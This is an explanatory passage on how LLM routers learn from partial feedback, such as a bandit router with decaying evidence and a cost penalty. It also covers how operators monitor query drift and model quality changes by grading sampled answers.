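Running 50 queries through 18 models takes 900 model calls. The reference answers often cost more, because someone who knows the task may have to write them. New labels also don't solve the problem if another new task arrives a week later.

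### Learning from feedback

A router in use can collect labels continuously, but only for the models it chooses. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that learns from this partial feedback and discards old evidence. For each request, it picks the model with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus for uncertainty − cost penalty

A separate linear regression for each model predicts that model's quality from 26 numbers computed from the query. The bonus makes the router occasionally try models it has little data on. The cost penalty rises when recent spending is above the budget and falls when it is below.

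With each new request, all earlier evidence loses 0.3% of its weight. A result from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and a result from 1,000 requests ago about 5%. This lets the router respond when a provider changes a model, a problem that reweighting can't fix. However, the evidence across all models can never total more than the weight of 1 / 0.003 ≈ 333 new requests, so a model that receives a tenth of the traffic has the equivalent of about 33 results for fitting 26 coefficients. To compensate, the bonus grows for models that the router hasn't tried recently.

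Taberner-Miller tested an adaptive router on 1,824 prompts with three models whose prices differed by a factor of about 530. After simulated changes in price and quality, adapting raised average quality by up to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spending stayed within 0.4% of the budget, and the router learned to use a new model after about 142 requests.

These results depend on scoring the answers, which a language model did here. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) reduces the number of scores needed by choosing when to ask for them. It assumes the operator can get feedback on past queries, which may mean storing the answers and relying on noisy judgements. Its experiments replay fixed benchmarks, so they may miss how real users change over time. Online learning also doesn't guarantee good choices, since *OrcaRouter* did worst in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

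### Monitoring

An operator can monitor the incoming queries, the results or both. Tracking the share of queries in each language, their length and their distance from the training data reveals changes in what users ask and doesn't require grading answers. It can't reveal a change in a model, because that doesn't alter the queries.

Detecting that requires grading a sample of answers. Suppose the router predicts an average accuracy of 80% for the models it chose on 400 graded queries, but only 74% of the answers are correct. Chance would typically shift the result by about 2 points, so a 6-point shortfall is very unlikely to be random. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes methods for data streams that reset or reweight a model when its pattern of errors changes. These methods would apply to routers, but the evidence so far comes from simulated changes like Taberner-Miller's.

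An overall average can hide a problem in a small group. If Swahili makes up 5% of the traffic, a random sample of 400 answers contains about 20 in Swahili, and accuracy measured on so few answers varies by about 9 points by chance. The same 6-point shortfall would go unnoticed in Swahili unless the operator graded answers to extra Swahili queries.
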